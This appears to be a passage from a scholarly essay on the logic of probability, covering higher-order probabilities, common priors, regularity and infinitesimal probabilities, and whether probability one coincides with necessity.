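In *Higher Order Probabilities*, first presented in 1987, Kyburg (2013) argued that higher-order probabilities add nothing to the representation of uncertainty. He takes a set of possible probability functions P₁, P₂ and so on, and a second-order probability PP(i) that Pᵢ is the correct one. The probability a person uses for her decisions must be the average of the Pᵢ, weighted by PP, because otherwise a clever bettor could take advantage of her.

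To choose between actions, she weights the value of each action at each world w by PP(i) × Pᵢ(w), then sums over i and w. These weights form a single distribution over pairs ⟨i, w⟩. Its marginals are the second-order probabilities, which we get by summing over w, and the averaged first-order probabilities, which we get by summing over i.

Kyburg's example is a die that may be loaded, where i is the loading and w is the result of the tenth toss. Suppose someone gives probability 0.7 to the die being fair and 0.3 to its being loaded so that it lands on two half the time. Her probability of a two is 0.7 × 1/6 + 0.3 × 1/2, or about 0.27, so she should refuse an even-money bet on it. The loadings are long-run frequencies and PP is a degree of belief, but Kyburg sees no obstacle to combining them. If she knew the frequency, she would know how to distribute her beliefs about the tenth toss, provided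 that it is an ordinary toss that has not yet happened.

Kyburg admits that many joint distributions have the same marginals, so the marginals alone may lose information. For example, suppose that a bag contains two coins, and somebody draws one at random and tosses it. If one coin always lands heads and the other always lands tails, each coin has probability 1/2 of being drawn, and heads has probability 1/2. Both probabilities are the same if the coins are fair. Kyburg's reduction therefore needs the joint distribution, although he summarises it as replacing higher-order probabilities with marginals. He also allows that using two levels may save calculation. Brian Skyrms had used constraints on higher-order probabilities to derive Richard Jeffrey's rule for learning from an uncertain observation. Under this rule, the new probability of B is the average of its old probabilities given A and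 given not-A, weighted by the new probabilities of A and not-A.

Frisch and Haddawy answer Kyburg in a footnote. They object that the second-order probability need not always be the average of the first-order ones, and that his construction also requires Miller's principle. They do not explain the second objection, but the example of the wet world and the dry world, where the chances of rain are 3/4 and 1/4, illustrates it.

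| Distribution | Chance 3/4, rain | Chance 3/4, dry | Chance 1/4, rain | Chance 1/4, dry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kyburg's products | 3/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 3/8 |
| The two worlds | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |

Both rows have the same marginals, since each chance has probability 1/2 and so does rain. They differ in the probability of rain given that its chance is 3/4, which is 3/4 under Kyburg's product and 1 in the two worlds. Anyone who multiplies PP(i) by Pᵢ(w) already assumes Miller's principle.

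The objection is correct, but it helps Frisch and Haddawy less than they may have hoped. The second row is also a joint distribution, so Kyburg could still describe the case with one measure, though he would have to treat 3/4 not as a conditional probability but as a number assigned to each world in addition to its weight. The footnote also defends only logics in which Miller's principle can fail, and PD4 has the principle built in. Kyburg's reduction works for the urns and coins that PD4 was designed for.

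### Pearl and the choice of a partition

Judea Pearl went further in *Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?* (2013). He argued that a classical model already contains the distinction between a sure judgement of 50% and an unsure one, without a distribution over probabilities. People make this distinction in ordinary speech when they are sure of 50% for a coin from their pocket but unsure of it for a coin that a gambler made in a basement.

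Pearl follows a suggestion of the statistician Bruno de Finetti. A probability assessment is uncertain when it would change substantially if we learned that certain other events, which Pearl calls contingencies, were true. The gambler's coin has a 0.8 probability of being fair, a 0.1 probability of having a 60% chance of heads, and a 0.1 probability of having a 40% chance. The assessment "50%" would move to 60% or 40% if we learned of the bias, and its variance is 0.1 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.1² = 0.002. The pocket coin has the same contingencies, but they are so improbable that the variance is close to 0. Specifying how the toss depends on the contingencies therefore also specifies how certain the assessment is.

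A football match shows how the measure of confidence responds to news. A team's chance of winning is 0.7 if its star player is not suspended, the field is dry and the players get a bonus, and it falls by 0.1 for each of these conditions that fails. With probabilities of 0.6 for the suspension, 0.7 for a dry field and 0.2 for the bonus, the overall probability of a win is 0.53, with a standard deviation of about 0.078. If a committee member then rules out the suspension and a weather report favours a wet field by four to one, the probability rises to about 0.556 and the standard deviation falls to about 0.063.

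Pearl also doubts that higher-order probabilities have any empirical content of their own. Bets on a single toss cannot distinguish someone who believes in a two-stage lottery from someone who believes in an equivalent one-stage lottery. Repeated tosses can reveal more, but one measure can represent what they reveal. If we toss the coin from the bag twice, a measure on pairs of tosses gives two heads a probability of 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.275, far above the 0.35 × 0.35 = 0.1225 it would be if the tosses were independent. The same measure gives the probability of another head after one head as 0.275/0.35, or about 0.79.

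*The Random Conditional Distribution for Higher-Order Probabilistic Inference* (2019) develops Pearl's position for programming languages that compute with probabilities. In this work, a higher-order probability is a conditional expectation that comes entirely from the original model, as X does for the bag.

It is hard to say which events count as contingencies. Pearl imagines a hidden bell that will ring if and only if an ordinary coin lands heads. Given whether the bell rings, the probability of heads is 1 or 0, yet the story makes no one less sure that the coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. He concludes that an event's effects are not contingencies for it, and restricts its contingencies to its direct causes and the direct causes of whatever we have observed.

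In the bag example, the chance of heads depends on how we partition the four worlds. It is 1, 0.5 or 0 if we divide them by type of coin, 1 or 0 if we divide them by result, and 0.35 if we leave them undivided. The measure is the same each time, so it does not determine which of these is "the" chance. Pearl gets his partition from a causal network, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, and says that reversing the arrows changes the degree of confidence even when the joint distribution stays the same. His claim is therefore true of causal networks, but a probability space alone lacks the information needed to choose a partition. Frisch and Haddawy add that information by giving each world its own distribution.

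### Beliefs as events

The logician Haim Gaifman, whose work PD4 draws on, had added this extra information to Kolmogorov's framework in 1986. His models are ordinary probability spaces with one further function, pr, which takes an event A and an interval I and returns the event that the probability of A lies in I. For the bag, pr applied to heads and the interval from 0.5 to 1 returns {w₁, w₂, w₃}, which has probability 0.5. Since the result is an event, pr can be applied to it again. Gaifman's pr is an operator, but it acts on sets, as complement and intersection do.

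According to Halpern, Gaifman proved that when Miller's principle holds, the laws of S5 are exactly the sentences about "has probability 1" that hold with probability 1 in his models. This is consistent with the bag example, where "possibly the coin will necessarily land heads, and possibly it will necessarily land tails" is true before the draw, though it contradicts S5. In Gaifman's version, "necessarily" and "possibly" both refer to pr, the chances after the draw, so the sentence is false at all four worlds. Only the overall measure represents the uncertainty before the draw, and these sentences have no symbol for that measure.

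In *On the Triviality of High-Order Probabilistic Beliefs* (1997), the game theorist Dov Samet studies what happens when one distribution at each world has to serve for beliefs of every order. He observes that Kolmogorov's model can represent degrees of belief in events but offers no sensible way to treat the beliefs themselves as events. In the 1960s Kripke and the economist John Harsanyi independently solved this by attaching beliefs to each element of the model's underlying set. A belief is then the set of elements it is attached to. Harsanyi needed this for games in which players must form beliefs about one another's beliefs. He had no interest in formal languages, so his theory has many measures but no operator.

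Samet compares three requirements on a person's beliefs:

- Triviality: if she believes A to degree p, she is certain that she does.
- Averaging: her degree of belief in A is the average of the degrees she might have, weighted by how strongly she believes that she has each of them.
- Reflection: her degree of belief in A, given that she believes A to degree p, is p. This is Miller's principle for exact values.

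Triviality implies averaging, and Samet proves that averaging is equivalent to reflection in finite models. The example with one rainy world and one dry world is not a counterexample, because it uses separate distributions for the two orders of probability. If each world has a single distribution for both orders, the probability of rain at the rainy world is 3/4, but the average is 3/4 × 3/4 + 1/4 × 1/4 = 5/8, so both averaging and reflection fail.

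His main theorem is that someone whose beliefs satisfy averaging must be certain that they satisfy triviality. The proof uses a random walk in which the distribution at each world gives the chances of the next step. Averaging means that the walker's position has the same distribution after two steps as after one, and so after any number of steps. A walk on finitely many worlds eventually enters a set that it never leaves, and each such closed set has only one distribution that a further step leaves unchanged. All the worlds in a closed set must therefore have this distribution, which makes the set a cell of a partition. Any remaining worlds have mixtures of the cells' distributions, and no world gives them any probability.

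The bag is an example if we add a world w₀ for the time before the draw. The distribution at w₀ mixes those of the three types of coin with weights 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and gives w₀ itself no weight. If the distributions are chances at successive times, this is what we should expect. If they are one person's beliefs at one time, her position at w₀ is peculiar, because she believes to degree 0.35 that the coin will land heads but is certain that her degree of belief is 1, 0.5 or 0.

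The same oddity appears whenever averaging holds and triviality fails. The person's distribution must then mix at least two cells. Let E be one of them, with weight a between 0 and 1. At every world she considers possible, she is either certain that E is true or certain that it is false. She is therefore certain that her degree of belief in E is 1 or 0, when it is in fact a.

So someone who is unsure of her own degrees of belief, but not certain of any falsehood about them, must violate averaging, as the viewer of Williamson's clock does. A measure with a partition cannot describe her, because the conditional probability given a cell is the same throughout the cell, so she would always know her own degrees of belief. Williamson needs only one prior measure, but he combines it with an accessibility relation that does not partition the worlds.

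### People who start from different measures

Economists often assume that everybody starts from the same measure, the common prior, and conditions it on private information. Each person has her own partition, so her degree of belief in A is a random variable. With one measure and several partitions, a theorist can represent what Ben believes about Anna's beliefs about Ben.

This assumption excludes a kind of disagreement that seems possible. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) sets out the economist Robert Aumann's theorem that two people with a common prior cannot have different degrees of belief in an event when those degrees are common knowledge. Something is common knowledge when both people know it, both know that both know it, and so on. Suppose it is common knowledge that Anna's probability for A is 0.9. Then there is an event C that is a union of cells of her partition,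 and her probability for A is 0.9 in each of those cells, so P(A | C) = 0.9. If Ben's probability for A is also common knowledge, C is a union of his cells too, and by the same reasoning his probability equals P(A | C), which is 0.9.

Two people can know each other's probabilities and still disagree. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* gives a case where one person's probability is 1/2, the other's is 1/3, and each knows both numbers. The theorem does not apply because the second person does not know that the first knows his probability.

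*Probabilistic Models for Agents' Beliefs and Decisions* (2013) presents a restricted version of a logic by Ronald Fagin and Halpern. It acknowledges the common prior as a limitation, because all differences in belief must then come from different observations. If Anna and Ben have announced 0.9 and 0.3 for a horse and neither will revise their number, the simplest description gives them different priors. *Ambiguous Language and Differences in Beliefs* (2012) and *Common p-Belief with Plausibility Measures* (2025) both use models with a separate prior for each person, which include the common prior as a special case.

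Such cases count against using a single measure, but Kolmogorov's framework can still describe them. Anna and Ben can each have a probability function, P_Anna and P_Ben, on the same events. "Ben is 80% sure that Anna's probability is 0.9" then becomes P_Ben(X = 0.9) = 0.8, where X is the random variable that gives Anna's probability in each world. If Ben does not know Anna's prior, the prior must also vary from world to world, and the result is one of Harsanyi's models.

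### A bit chosen in an unknown way

Fagin and Halpern were interested in uncertainty that one may not want to put a number on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains their logic with an example in which a computer selects a bit, 0 or 1, in a way we know nothing about. Somebody then tosses a fair coin if the bit is 0, or a coin with a 2/3 chance of heads if it is 1.

The model has four worlds, one for each combination of bit and result. The two worlds with bit 0 share a distribution that gives 1/2 to each of them, and the two worlds with bit 1 share a distribution that gives 2/3 to heads and 1/3 to tails. An accessibility relation connects all four worlds and represents what we know. The language has □, for "it is known that", and P. We don't know that the chance of heads is 1/2, but it may be, so ¬□(P(H) = 1/2) and ◇(P(H) = 1/2) are both true. We know the chance is at least 1/2,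 since that is true at every world.

Fagin and Halpern also state conditions that can link the two kinds of uncertainty. Consistency requires the worlds that receive probability to be among those the person considers possible. Uniformity requires every world in a probability space to be assigned that same space, which is again Frisch and Haddawy's group condition. Unlike in the bag example, no single measure covers all the groups. *A First-Order Logic for Reasoning about Knowledge and Probability* (2019) extends the logic to sentences with "every" and "some", and to groups that may contain infinitely many people.

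To describe the case using a single measure, we have to give bit 1 some probability a, which gives heads probability 1/2 + a/6. If we treat the bits as equally likely, this is 7/12, but we were supposed to know nothing about them. We could put a further distribution over the possible values of a, but *Interval-Based Decisions for Reasoning Systems* (2013) objects that this only moves the problem up a level. At some level, we must either have a definite measure or accept an uncertainty that has no measure. If we have a definite measure, it is hard to see why we are certain of it but not of the ones below it.

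Refusing to choose a number makes it harder to learn from evidence. *Using Sets of Probability Measures to Represent Uncertainty* describes a coin whose chance of heads is either 1/3 or 2/3, with no probability attached to either. After 66 heads in 99 tosses, the probability of heads on the next toss is still "1/3 or 2/3". Someone who had started with any reasonable prior on the two possibilities would have learned a great deal, because the observed tosses are 2³³ (more than eight billion) times as probable if the chance of heads is 2/3 as they are if it is 1/3. Even if she had begun with odds of a million to one against the 2/3 chance, the odds would now be more than eight thousand to one in its favour.

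*A Logic for Reasoning about Evidence* (2014) finds the same fault in models where Alice chooses nonprobabilistically between a fair and a double-headed coin. Bob's probability for the next toss stays the same however many heads he sees, although a hundred heads in a row are very strong evidence of a double-headed coin. The paper proposes a logic in which one can also reason about evidence. Someone with a single measure can use conditioning, and this is the best reason to choose a value of *a* even when nothing in the situation dictates it.

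### Sentences without a probability

Kolmogorov assigns probabilities to a chosen family of sets, which need not include every set of outcomes. In a finite space, what we know may limit the family. Suppose we know only that a die lands odd half the time. The only events are then "odd", "even", the whole set and the empty set, so "six" is not assigned a probability. In infinite spaces the restriction can be unavoidable. Length cannot be extended to all subsets of the interval from 0 to 1 without losing countable additivity, the addition rule for infinite sequences of disjoint events.

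A mathematician can usually ignore sets that have no measure. But a logic with a probability operator that can express a sentence A can also express "A has probability 1/2", and that sentence needs a truth value even if A's truth set, the set of worlds where A is true, has no measure. In finite models where every world has its own weight, all truth sets have a measure. Frisch and Haddawy report that in Fagin and Halpern's logic without quantifiers, all truth sets have a measure if those of the simplest sentences do.

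This no longer suffices once the language has quantifiers. Pick a number at random between 0 and 1, and let V be a set of such numbers that has no length. Suppose a predicate of the language stands for V at every world. For each number x, "x is in V and is picked" is true at one world at most, so it has probability 0. But "some number in V is picked" is true at exactly the worlds where the result is in V, so it has no probability. It amounts to an "or" over uncountably many sentences, and such an "or" can lack a probability even when each of those sentences has one.

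The logician can exclude such models, as Nilsson did by allowing only finitely many sentences and no logical words outside the probability. She can also keep them and use bounds instead of an exact probability. The inner measure of a set is the largest probability of any event inside it, and the outer measure is the smallest probability of any event that contains it. For "six" on the half-known die, these are 0 and 1/2. Fagin and Halpern use them as rough lower and upper limits on the probability, but many statements that give an exact probability then have no clear truth value.

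### Conditions with probability zero

Kolmogorov's ratio defines P(A | B) only when B has positive probability, so the translation of chances into conditional probabilities has the same limit. If a machine produces coins whose chance of heads is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the event that the chance is exactly 0.7 has probability 0, and the ratio does not define the probability of heads given that event.

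Kolmogorov had a more general definition for such cases, which requires only that the conditional probabilities average out correctly over every range of positive probability. For example, heads must have probability 0.7 given that the chance lies between 0.6 and 0.8. Setting the probability of heads equal to the chance at every value meets this requirement. But so does an assignment that changes only the value at 0.7, giving heads probability 0 there, because a single point does not affect any average. The measure therefore never determines the conditional probability at any single value of the chance.

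Frisch and Haddawy's first-order distributions do determine it, because each world is assigned one directly. The advantage is limited, because their group condition does not apply to worlds that together have probability 0. A sentence about the probability of heads given a chance of exactly 0.7 would also be undefined in their logic, because it uses the same ratio.

Popper functions, named after Karl Popper, avoid the ratio by taking conditional probability as basic. A Popper function assigns a number to every pair of sentences. If the condition is a contradiction, every sentence gets the value 1; otherwise the function obeys the usual laws of probability. The probability of "A and B" given C is the probability of A given C, multiplied by the probability of B given C and A together. This is von Wright's rule for conjunction. His axioms would have become inconsistent with P(p/p) = 1, but a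 Popper function stays consistent because of how it treats contradictions. The ordinary probability of A is its probability given a tautology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many logicians who interpret sentences by probabilities start from conditional ones for this reason.

Suppose we learn that the number picked at random between 0 and 1 was either 1/4 or 3/4. One Popper function can give each number probability 1/2, even though the condition had probability 0. Another can give 9/10 to one and 1/10 to the other. Both satisfy the product rule, because it multiplies these values by 0, and the two functions can agree on every unconditional probability. A theorist who adopts Popper functions therefore has to choose between them on other grounds, such as symmetry, and can no longer derive all her probability claims from Kolmogorov's single measure.

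## Whether probability one is the same as necessity

If an event can happen but has probability 0, then its not happening has probability 1 but isn't necessary. Whether such events exist depends mainly on the number of possible outcomes. A probability measure can always avoid them when there are finitely many outcomes, but no ordinary measure can when the outcomes form a continuous range.

### Worlds that carry no weight

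In 1962 Rescher read "necessarily" as "with probability 1" and found that, for a finite space, S5 is "nothing more than a propositional probability logic" (quoted by Frisch and Haddawy). For example, a fair die has six worlds, each with a weight of 1/6, so a sentence that is false at even one of them has a probability of at most 5/6. Only sentences that are true at all six worlds have probability 1, and this is the simplest rule for □. So whatever has probability 1 is true, which is the law □A → A. The other two laws, □A → □□A and ◇A → □◇A, hold because the worlds share one measure, which makes "A has probability 1" true at all of them or at none.

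If we add a seventh world, where the die comes to rest on its edge, and give it probability 0, "The die shows a number from one to six" still has probability 1. But it is false at the new world, so □A → A fails there. The other laws still hold because they depend only on the probability measure, which all the worlds share. The result is KD45, the logic for beliefs that can be mistaken.

Halpern proved that if the worlds are countable, meaning that they can be arranged in a list, even an endless one, then the worlds where someone is certain of a falsehood have a total probability of 0. He also proved that a sentence is a law of S5 exactly when the claim that it is certain is a law of KD45. For example, □A → A is a law of S5. It is not a law of KD45, but □(□A → A) is. A person can be certain of something false, but she is still certain that if she is certain of it, then it is true.

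In a finite space, we can make probability 1 and necessity coincide again. Anyone who thinks the die could land on its edge can give that world a tiny positive weight, and anyone who thinks this is impossible can leave that world out.

An infinite list of worlds already limits this freedom. Suppose we toss a fair coin until it lands heads. The first heads comes on the first toss with probability 1/2, on the second with probability 1/4, on the third with probability 1/8, and so on. These probabilities add up to 1, so the case where the coin lands tails forever has probability 0. We could give that case a positive probability only by dropping the assumption that heads has probability 1/2 on every toss, whatever the earlier results.

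### A number picked at random

Frisch and Haddawy's example is a real number picked at random between 0 and 1. The probability that the number falls in an interval is the length of the interval. Since any particular number lies in intervals as short as we like, its own probability is 0. Yet some number will come up. Compare these two formulas:

- ∀x P₀ Picked(x) ∧ P₁ ∃x Picked(x)
- ∀x □¬Picked(x) ∧ □∃x Picked(x)

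The formula with P describes the draw and is true in a model of it. The formula with □ cannot be true in any serial model that has the same individuals at every world. At any accessible world, its right half requires some number to come up, say 0.3. But its left half rules out 0.3 at every accessible world. (At a dead end both halves would hold trivially, so the argument needs seriality.)

Choosing another measure does not help, because every ordinary measure gives probability 0 to all but countably many of the numbers between 0 and 1. At most one outcome can have a probability above 1/2, at most two above 1/3, and in general fewer than *n* above 1/*n*. We can therefore list all the outcomes with positive probability, but no list contains every number between 0 and 1.

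Probability 1 and necessity differ over infinite conjunctions. If every sentence in a set is necessary, so is their conjunction, however large the set. The Barcan formula, ∀x□A → □∀xA, expresses this principle for models with a fixed domain. The same principle holds for probability 1 when the set is countable, because each sentence's negation has probability 0 and a countable sum of zeros is 0. It can fail when the set is uncountable.

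This is why Frisch and Haddawy need "every" and "some" to state the difference. A sentence without quantifiers mentions only finitely many events, which divide the space into finitely many pieces. The reasoning about the die applies to these pieces, so the laws of KD45 hold for the random number too.

The reading of certainty as truth at all accessible worlds fails. Halpern suggested that in an uncountable space a world should count as accessible if it belongs to every set with probability 1. For the random number, no world qualifies, since for each number the set of all the others has probability 1. With no accessible worlds, even a contradiction is necessary at every world, although a contradiction never has probability 1. Halpern says that his proofs carry over to such spaces with essentially no change, but this part does not.

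If 0.3 comes up, then the proposition "0.3 will not come up" was false even though it had probability 1. The same is true for any other number that comes up, so at every world some proposition with probability 1 is false.

### The bet that can only lose

Some philosophers conclude that no possible proposition should have probability 0, a requirement known as regularity. Abner Shimony argued for it in 1955 with a betting argument, which *The Dutch Book Argument for Regularity* (2018) sets out in steps. If your probability for A is *p*, *p* pounds is a fair price for a bet that pays £1 if A is true, and you may buy or sell the bet at that price. So if *p* is 0, you may give the bet away. But if A is possible, you could then lose £1, and you cannot gain anything.

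The usual betting arguments for the axioms of probability show that someone who violates them can be made to lose money in every possible world. Shimony's bettor loses in some worlds and breaks even in the others, and the expected loss is 0 by the bettor's own probabilities. Shimony's argument therefore needs a stricter standard of rationality. Shaffer replies that de Finetti, Ramsey and Levi all rejected this standard, and that relying on it begs the question.

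Shimony is right that keeping the bet can never turn out worse than giving it away. But a person can act on this without changing her probabilities, by adopting the rule that between two options with the same expected value, she takes the one that does better in some worlds and worse in none. The betting argument supports this rule at least as well as it supports a positive probability for A. *Strict Coherence on Many-Valued Events* extends the link between Shimony's standard and regularity to events that can occur to a degree, but accepting the standard is as optional for these events as for ordinary ones.

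David Lewis and Brian Skyrms gave another argument for regularity. If A has probability 0, it keeps that probability after you learn any B with positive probability, so you would stubbornly reject A whatever the evidence. Easwaran (2014) replies in *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences* that this depends on whether you can learn propositions with probability 0. If you can, and if conditional probability is not just Kolmogorov's ratio, learning one of them can raise the probability of A to any value. If you can't, you could never learn A, so giving it a low probability is hardly stubborn. Easwaran adds that defenders of regularity face the same difficulty, because a proposition with a vanishingly small probability can become probable only when someone learns another such proposition.

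### Infinitesimal probabilities

For a fair draw from infinitely many outcomes, regularity requires each outcome to have an infinitesimal probability. An infinitesimal is a number greater than 0 but smaller than 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and every other such fraction. No real number is infinitesimal, but larger number systems such as the hyperreals, which Abraham Robinson constructed in the 1960s, contain infinitesimals. *Non-Archimedean Probability* (2011) contains a short proof of the requirement. Suppose each outcome has the same positive probability ε. If ε is not infinitesimal, then *n* × ε is greater than 1 for some whole number *n*, so a set of *n* outcomes would have a probability above 1.

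*Popper Functions, Lexicographical Probability, and Non-Archimedean Probability* (2016) describes one construction that defines probabilities on the infinite space using its finite subsets. For each finite set of outcomes, some share of the set belongs to a given event, and the event's probability is the whole pattern of these shares. Two patterns count as the same number if they agree on a "large" collection of finite sets, and an ultrafilter determines which collections are large.

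Regularity then requires only that, for each outcome, the finite sets containing it form a large collection. The outcome 0.3 makes up a positive share of each of these sets, so its probability is positive. But the finite sets that contain 0.3 and at least a million other numbers also form a large collection, and 0.3 makes up less than a millionth of each. The same holds if we replace a million with any larger number, so the probability of 0.3 is infinitesimal.

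With these infinitesimal probabilities, only a sentence that is true at every world has probability 1, so necessity and probability 1 coincide again. Frisch and Haddawy's formula with P no longer describes the draw, because each number has a probability slightly above 0. In *Infinitesimal Probabilities*, Benci, Horsten and Wenmackers (2018) also claim the advantage of perfect additivity, which means that the probabilities of any collection of mutually exclusive events add up to the probability of their union. In *Non-Archimedean Probability*, every set of outcomes is an event, so every sentence's truth set has a probability.

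### An infinite run of heads

In 2007 Timothy Williamson argued that regularity fails even if probabilities can be infinitesimal. His example is a fair coin tossed once a second for ever. Let *x* be the probability that every toss lands heads, and *y* the probability that every toss from the second onwards does. The first toss is independent of the rest, so *x* = *y*/2.

Now suppose someone starts tossing another fair coin at the moment of the first coin's second toss. Its chance of always landing heads should also be *x*, because starting a second later makes no difference. But that chance should also equal *y*, because from then on the two coins are tossed at the same times and do not differ in any relevant way. So *x* = *y*, and since *x* = *y*/2, both are 0. The argument does not depend on *x* being a real number.

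A defender of regularity has to say which step of Williamson's argument is wrong. In a model with infinitesimals, "heads on every toss" is true of one infinite sequence. "Heads from the second toss on" is true of two, since the first toss can land either way. If each sequence has probability ε, the two events have probabilities ε and 2ε. Colin Howson (2019), in *Timothy Williamson's coin-flipping argument*, concludes that this refutes the argument, which relies on the two events having the same structure. Benci and colleagues object that the argument mixes different models. Parker, in *Symmetry Arguments Against Regular Probability*, answers that Howson is talking about the sets that represent the events, whereas Williamson is talking about the runs of tosses themselves, which are alike in every way that matters.

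Parker has the stronger argument. The model with ε and 2ε is consistent, so Williamson has not shown that regularity contradicts the laws of probability. But in that model, the chance of an endless run of heads depends on whether somebody tossed the coin once beforehand, or on when the run begins, and neither should matter if the coin is fair.

The same conflict arises without coins. Suppose a pointer can stop anywhere on a circle. We mark a point, then another one radian further round, and so on forever. No two marks coincide, because a full turn is an irrational number of radians. If we rotate the whole set by one radian, each mark moves to the place of the next, and we get the same set without its first point. Regularity makes the rotated set less probable, since the missing point has a positive probability. But if the pointer favours no direction, both sets should have the same probability.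 An ordinary measure satisfies this by giving both 0. *More Trouble for Regular Probabilities* finds such conflicts even for simple, bounded and countable sets, and concludes that physical laws that are the same at all places and times cannot determine regular chances.

### More distinctions than beliefs contain

Easwaran's own objection is that hyperreal probabilities have too much structure. They distinguish between a probability of ε and one of 2ε for the same event, and it is hard to see what in a person's beliefs could settle which is right. *History of Archimedean and non-Archimedean approaches to uniform processes* (2025) reports Alexander Pruss's related claim that from any probability function with infinitesimals we can define another that leads to the same decisions.

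Suppose we double the infinitesimal part of every probability. The probabilities still sum to 1, because their infinitesimal parts sum to zero. If two options have ordinary payoffs, we compare them first by the ordinary parts of the probabilities and use the infinitesimal parts only to break ties, so the doubling never changes which option is better. Some infinitesimal differences do matter, however. If heads has probability 1/2 + ε and tails 1/2 − ε, you should prefer a bet on heads to the same bet on tails, but if each has probability 1/2, you should be indifferent.

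Some defenders answer the charge of arbitrariness by pointing out that mathematicians can specify one particular system of hyperreals. This settles which numbers are available but does not explain why a given belief should have one of them rather than another.

The philosopher Alan Hájek denies that rationality requires regularity, the principle that whatever is possible must have a positive probability. The principle has a logical version, about what is logically possible, and a metaphysical version, about what could really be so. His paper *Is Strict Coherence Coherent?* argues that combining regularity with the usual probability axioms is untenable. The earlier *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be* argues that every probability assignment has uncountably many "trouble spots", which are genuine possibilities to which it gives 0, an infinitesimal, a vague value or no value at all.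 On this view, replacing 0 with an infinitesimal still leaves a trouble spot.

### Leaving the gap open

Anyone who gives up regularity can agree with Frisch and Haddawy that necessity is stronger than probability 1. A language with both □ and P can state this directly. Whatever is necessary has probability 1, but ◇A and P₀A can both be true, for example when A is "0.3 will come up".

Easwaran thinks that people want infinitesimals because they look only at the numbers. A probability space also includes a set of possibilities, which already distinguishes a possible event with probability 0 from an impossible one, because only an impossible event corresponds to the empty set.

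This doesn't explain why people seem more confident that 0.3 will come up than that a contradiction is true, or more confident of "0.3 or 0.7" than of "0.3". De Finetti, Hájek and Easwaran suggest using conditional probabilities and subset relations to make such comparisons. Given that the number is 0.3 or 0.7, for example, "0.3" may have probability 1/2, while "0.3 or 0.7" has probability 1. Thong (2023), in *Primitive Conditional Probabilities, Subset Relations and Comparative Regularity*, presents a counterexample to all their proposals. The proposals correctly rank possible events above impossible ones, but rank some possible events wrongly against each other. The gap between probability 1 and necessity causes no inconsistency, but nobody has yet given a complete account of how possible events with probability 0 compare in likelihood.

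Leaving a gap between probability one and necessity weakens Frisch and Haddawy's slogan that probability runs from impossibility to necessity. We would expect the end points of such a scale to be impossibility and necessity. But in a continuous space, every necessary proposition has probability one, and so do uncountably many propositions that may turn out false.

### Events without single outcomes

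Mathematicians often treat two events as the same if they differ only by a set with probability 0. If a number is drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, "the number is below 0.5" and "the number is at most 0.5" then become one event, and "the number is exactly 0.3" becomes the impossible event. The resulting events form a Boolean algebra instead of a family of sets. A Boolean algebra is a system whose members combine through "and", "or" and "not" according to the laws of classical logic. In 1948 Kolmogorov proposed a theory of this kind, in which only the impossible event has probability 0.

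Cosyns based a modal theory on this idea in his 2025 thesis and gives a shorter version in *On the Foundations of Logic and Probability, II Modal Probability Spaces* (2026). He thinks that merging the events afterwards is convenient but does not explain why the original space contained null possibilities. He therefore begins with sentences, counting those that logically imply each other as one element of a Boolean algebra. He considers algebras on which some probability measure is positive for every element except the contradiction.

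Cosyns then uses a theorem by Marshall Stone to turn the algebra into a space of points. Each point is a consistent selection of one element from each pair of an element and its negation, so it resembles a possible world. A set of points is nowhere dense if every open region contains an open region that misses the set completely, as a single point on a line does. Cosyns calls nowhere dense sets impossible and all other sets possible, and he counts a sentence as necessary when its negation is impossible.

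In the spaces Cosyns uses, the events with probability 0 are exactly the nowhere dense ones, so a sentence has probability 0 if and only if it is impossible, and probability 1 if and only if it is necessary. Kolmogorov's axioms hold unchanged, including the addition rule for infinite sequences. The theory has no □ or ◇, because the modal terms belong to the metalanguage.

A continuous draw loses its single outcomes as separate events. Any event with positive probability can be divided without end into smaller events with positive probability. "Some number comes up" cannot be an infinite "or" of "0.3 comes up", "0.4 comes up" and so on, because each of these is now the impossible event. This matters little for measurements, since an instrument that reads 0.300 only narrows the number down to a short interval. It matters more for the coin, because "every toss lands heads" is an ordinary sentence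 about a simple process, yet it is impossible under this theory, as is every other complete sequence of results.

The puzzle also arises for the individual points of a space. When a space comes from a continuous draw, each point forms a nowhere dense set, so in Cosyns's terms each point is impossible, although together the points make up the necessary event. Cosyns can answer that no sentence of his language is true at just one point. But then his equivalence holds for every sentence of the language only because none of them describes a single world. He recognises that the space still contains non-empty sets with probability 0. Events that differ by such a set cannot be told apart, which he treats as a form of ignorance and calls agnoia.

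What counts as impossible also depends on the measure. Suppose that Anna is certain that a coin is fair and Ben is certain that its chance of heads is 2/3. Over infinitely many independent tosses, Anna gives probability 1 to the long-run share of heads being 1/2, and Ben gives probability 1 to its being 2/3. If events are merged according to Anna's measure, the outcome Ben is certain of becomes impossible, and the reverse holds for Ben's measure. Cosyns proves that suitable measures on one of his spaces agree about which events have probability 0, so Anna and Ben cannot share a space. This dependence on the measure is acceptable if "impossible" means "ruled out by what someone believes", but not if it describes what the coin can do.

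### Talagrand's limit

Cosyns also wants to derive probability from possibility, by starting with an algebra whose possible elements are already fixed and finding a measure that is positive for all of them. Such a measure exists only if the algebra meets two conditions. One is that it has no uncountable collection of mutually exclusive possible elements, because at most countably many of them could have positive probability. The other, weak countable distributivity, restricts how infinite combinations of "and" and "or" behave. John von Neumann asked whether these conditions are enough, and in 2008 Michel Talagrand proved that they are not. Some algebras meet both conditions and support Cosyns's modal logic, but every probability measure on them gives 0 to some possible element.

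John Kelley had found a condition in 1959 that determines which of these algebras have such a measure. It uses the intersection number of a family of events. Each finite list of events from the family gives a fraction, which is the largest number of events on the list that can all happen together, divided by the length of the list. The intersection number is the lower limit of these fractions over all lists. For the six single faces of a die it is 1/6, because only one face can come up on a roll.

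Kelley's condition is that we can sort the possible events into countably many families, each with an intersection number above 0. To see why this is necessary, suppose there is a suitable measure, and put the events with probability at least 1/2 into one family, those with probability at least 1/3 into another, and so on. If each of 30 events has probability at least 1/3, on average at least 10 of them happen, so at least 10 must be able to happen together. The intersection number of that family is therefore at least 1/3. Kelley proved that for the algebras Cosyns considers, the condition is also sufficient.

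Talagrand's theorem shows that there may be no probabilities that match a consistent account of what is possible. One can still merge the events of an existing probability space, because the space's own measure is then positive on everything possible.

### Venn's proposal to do without modality

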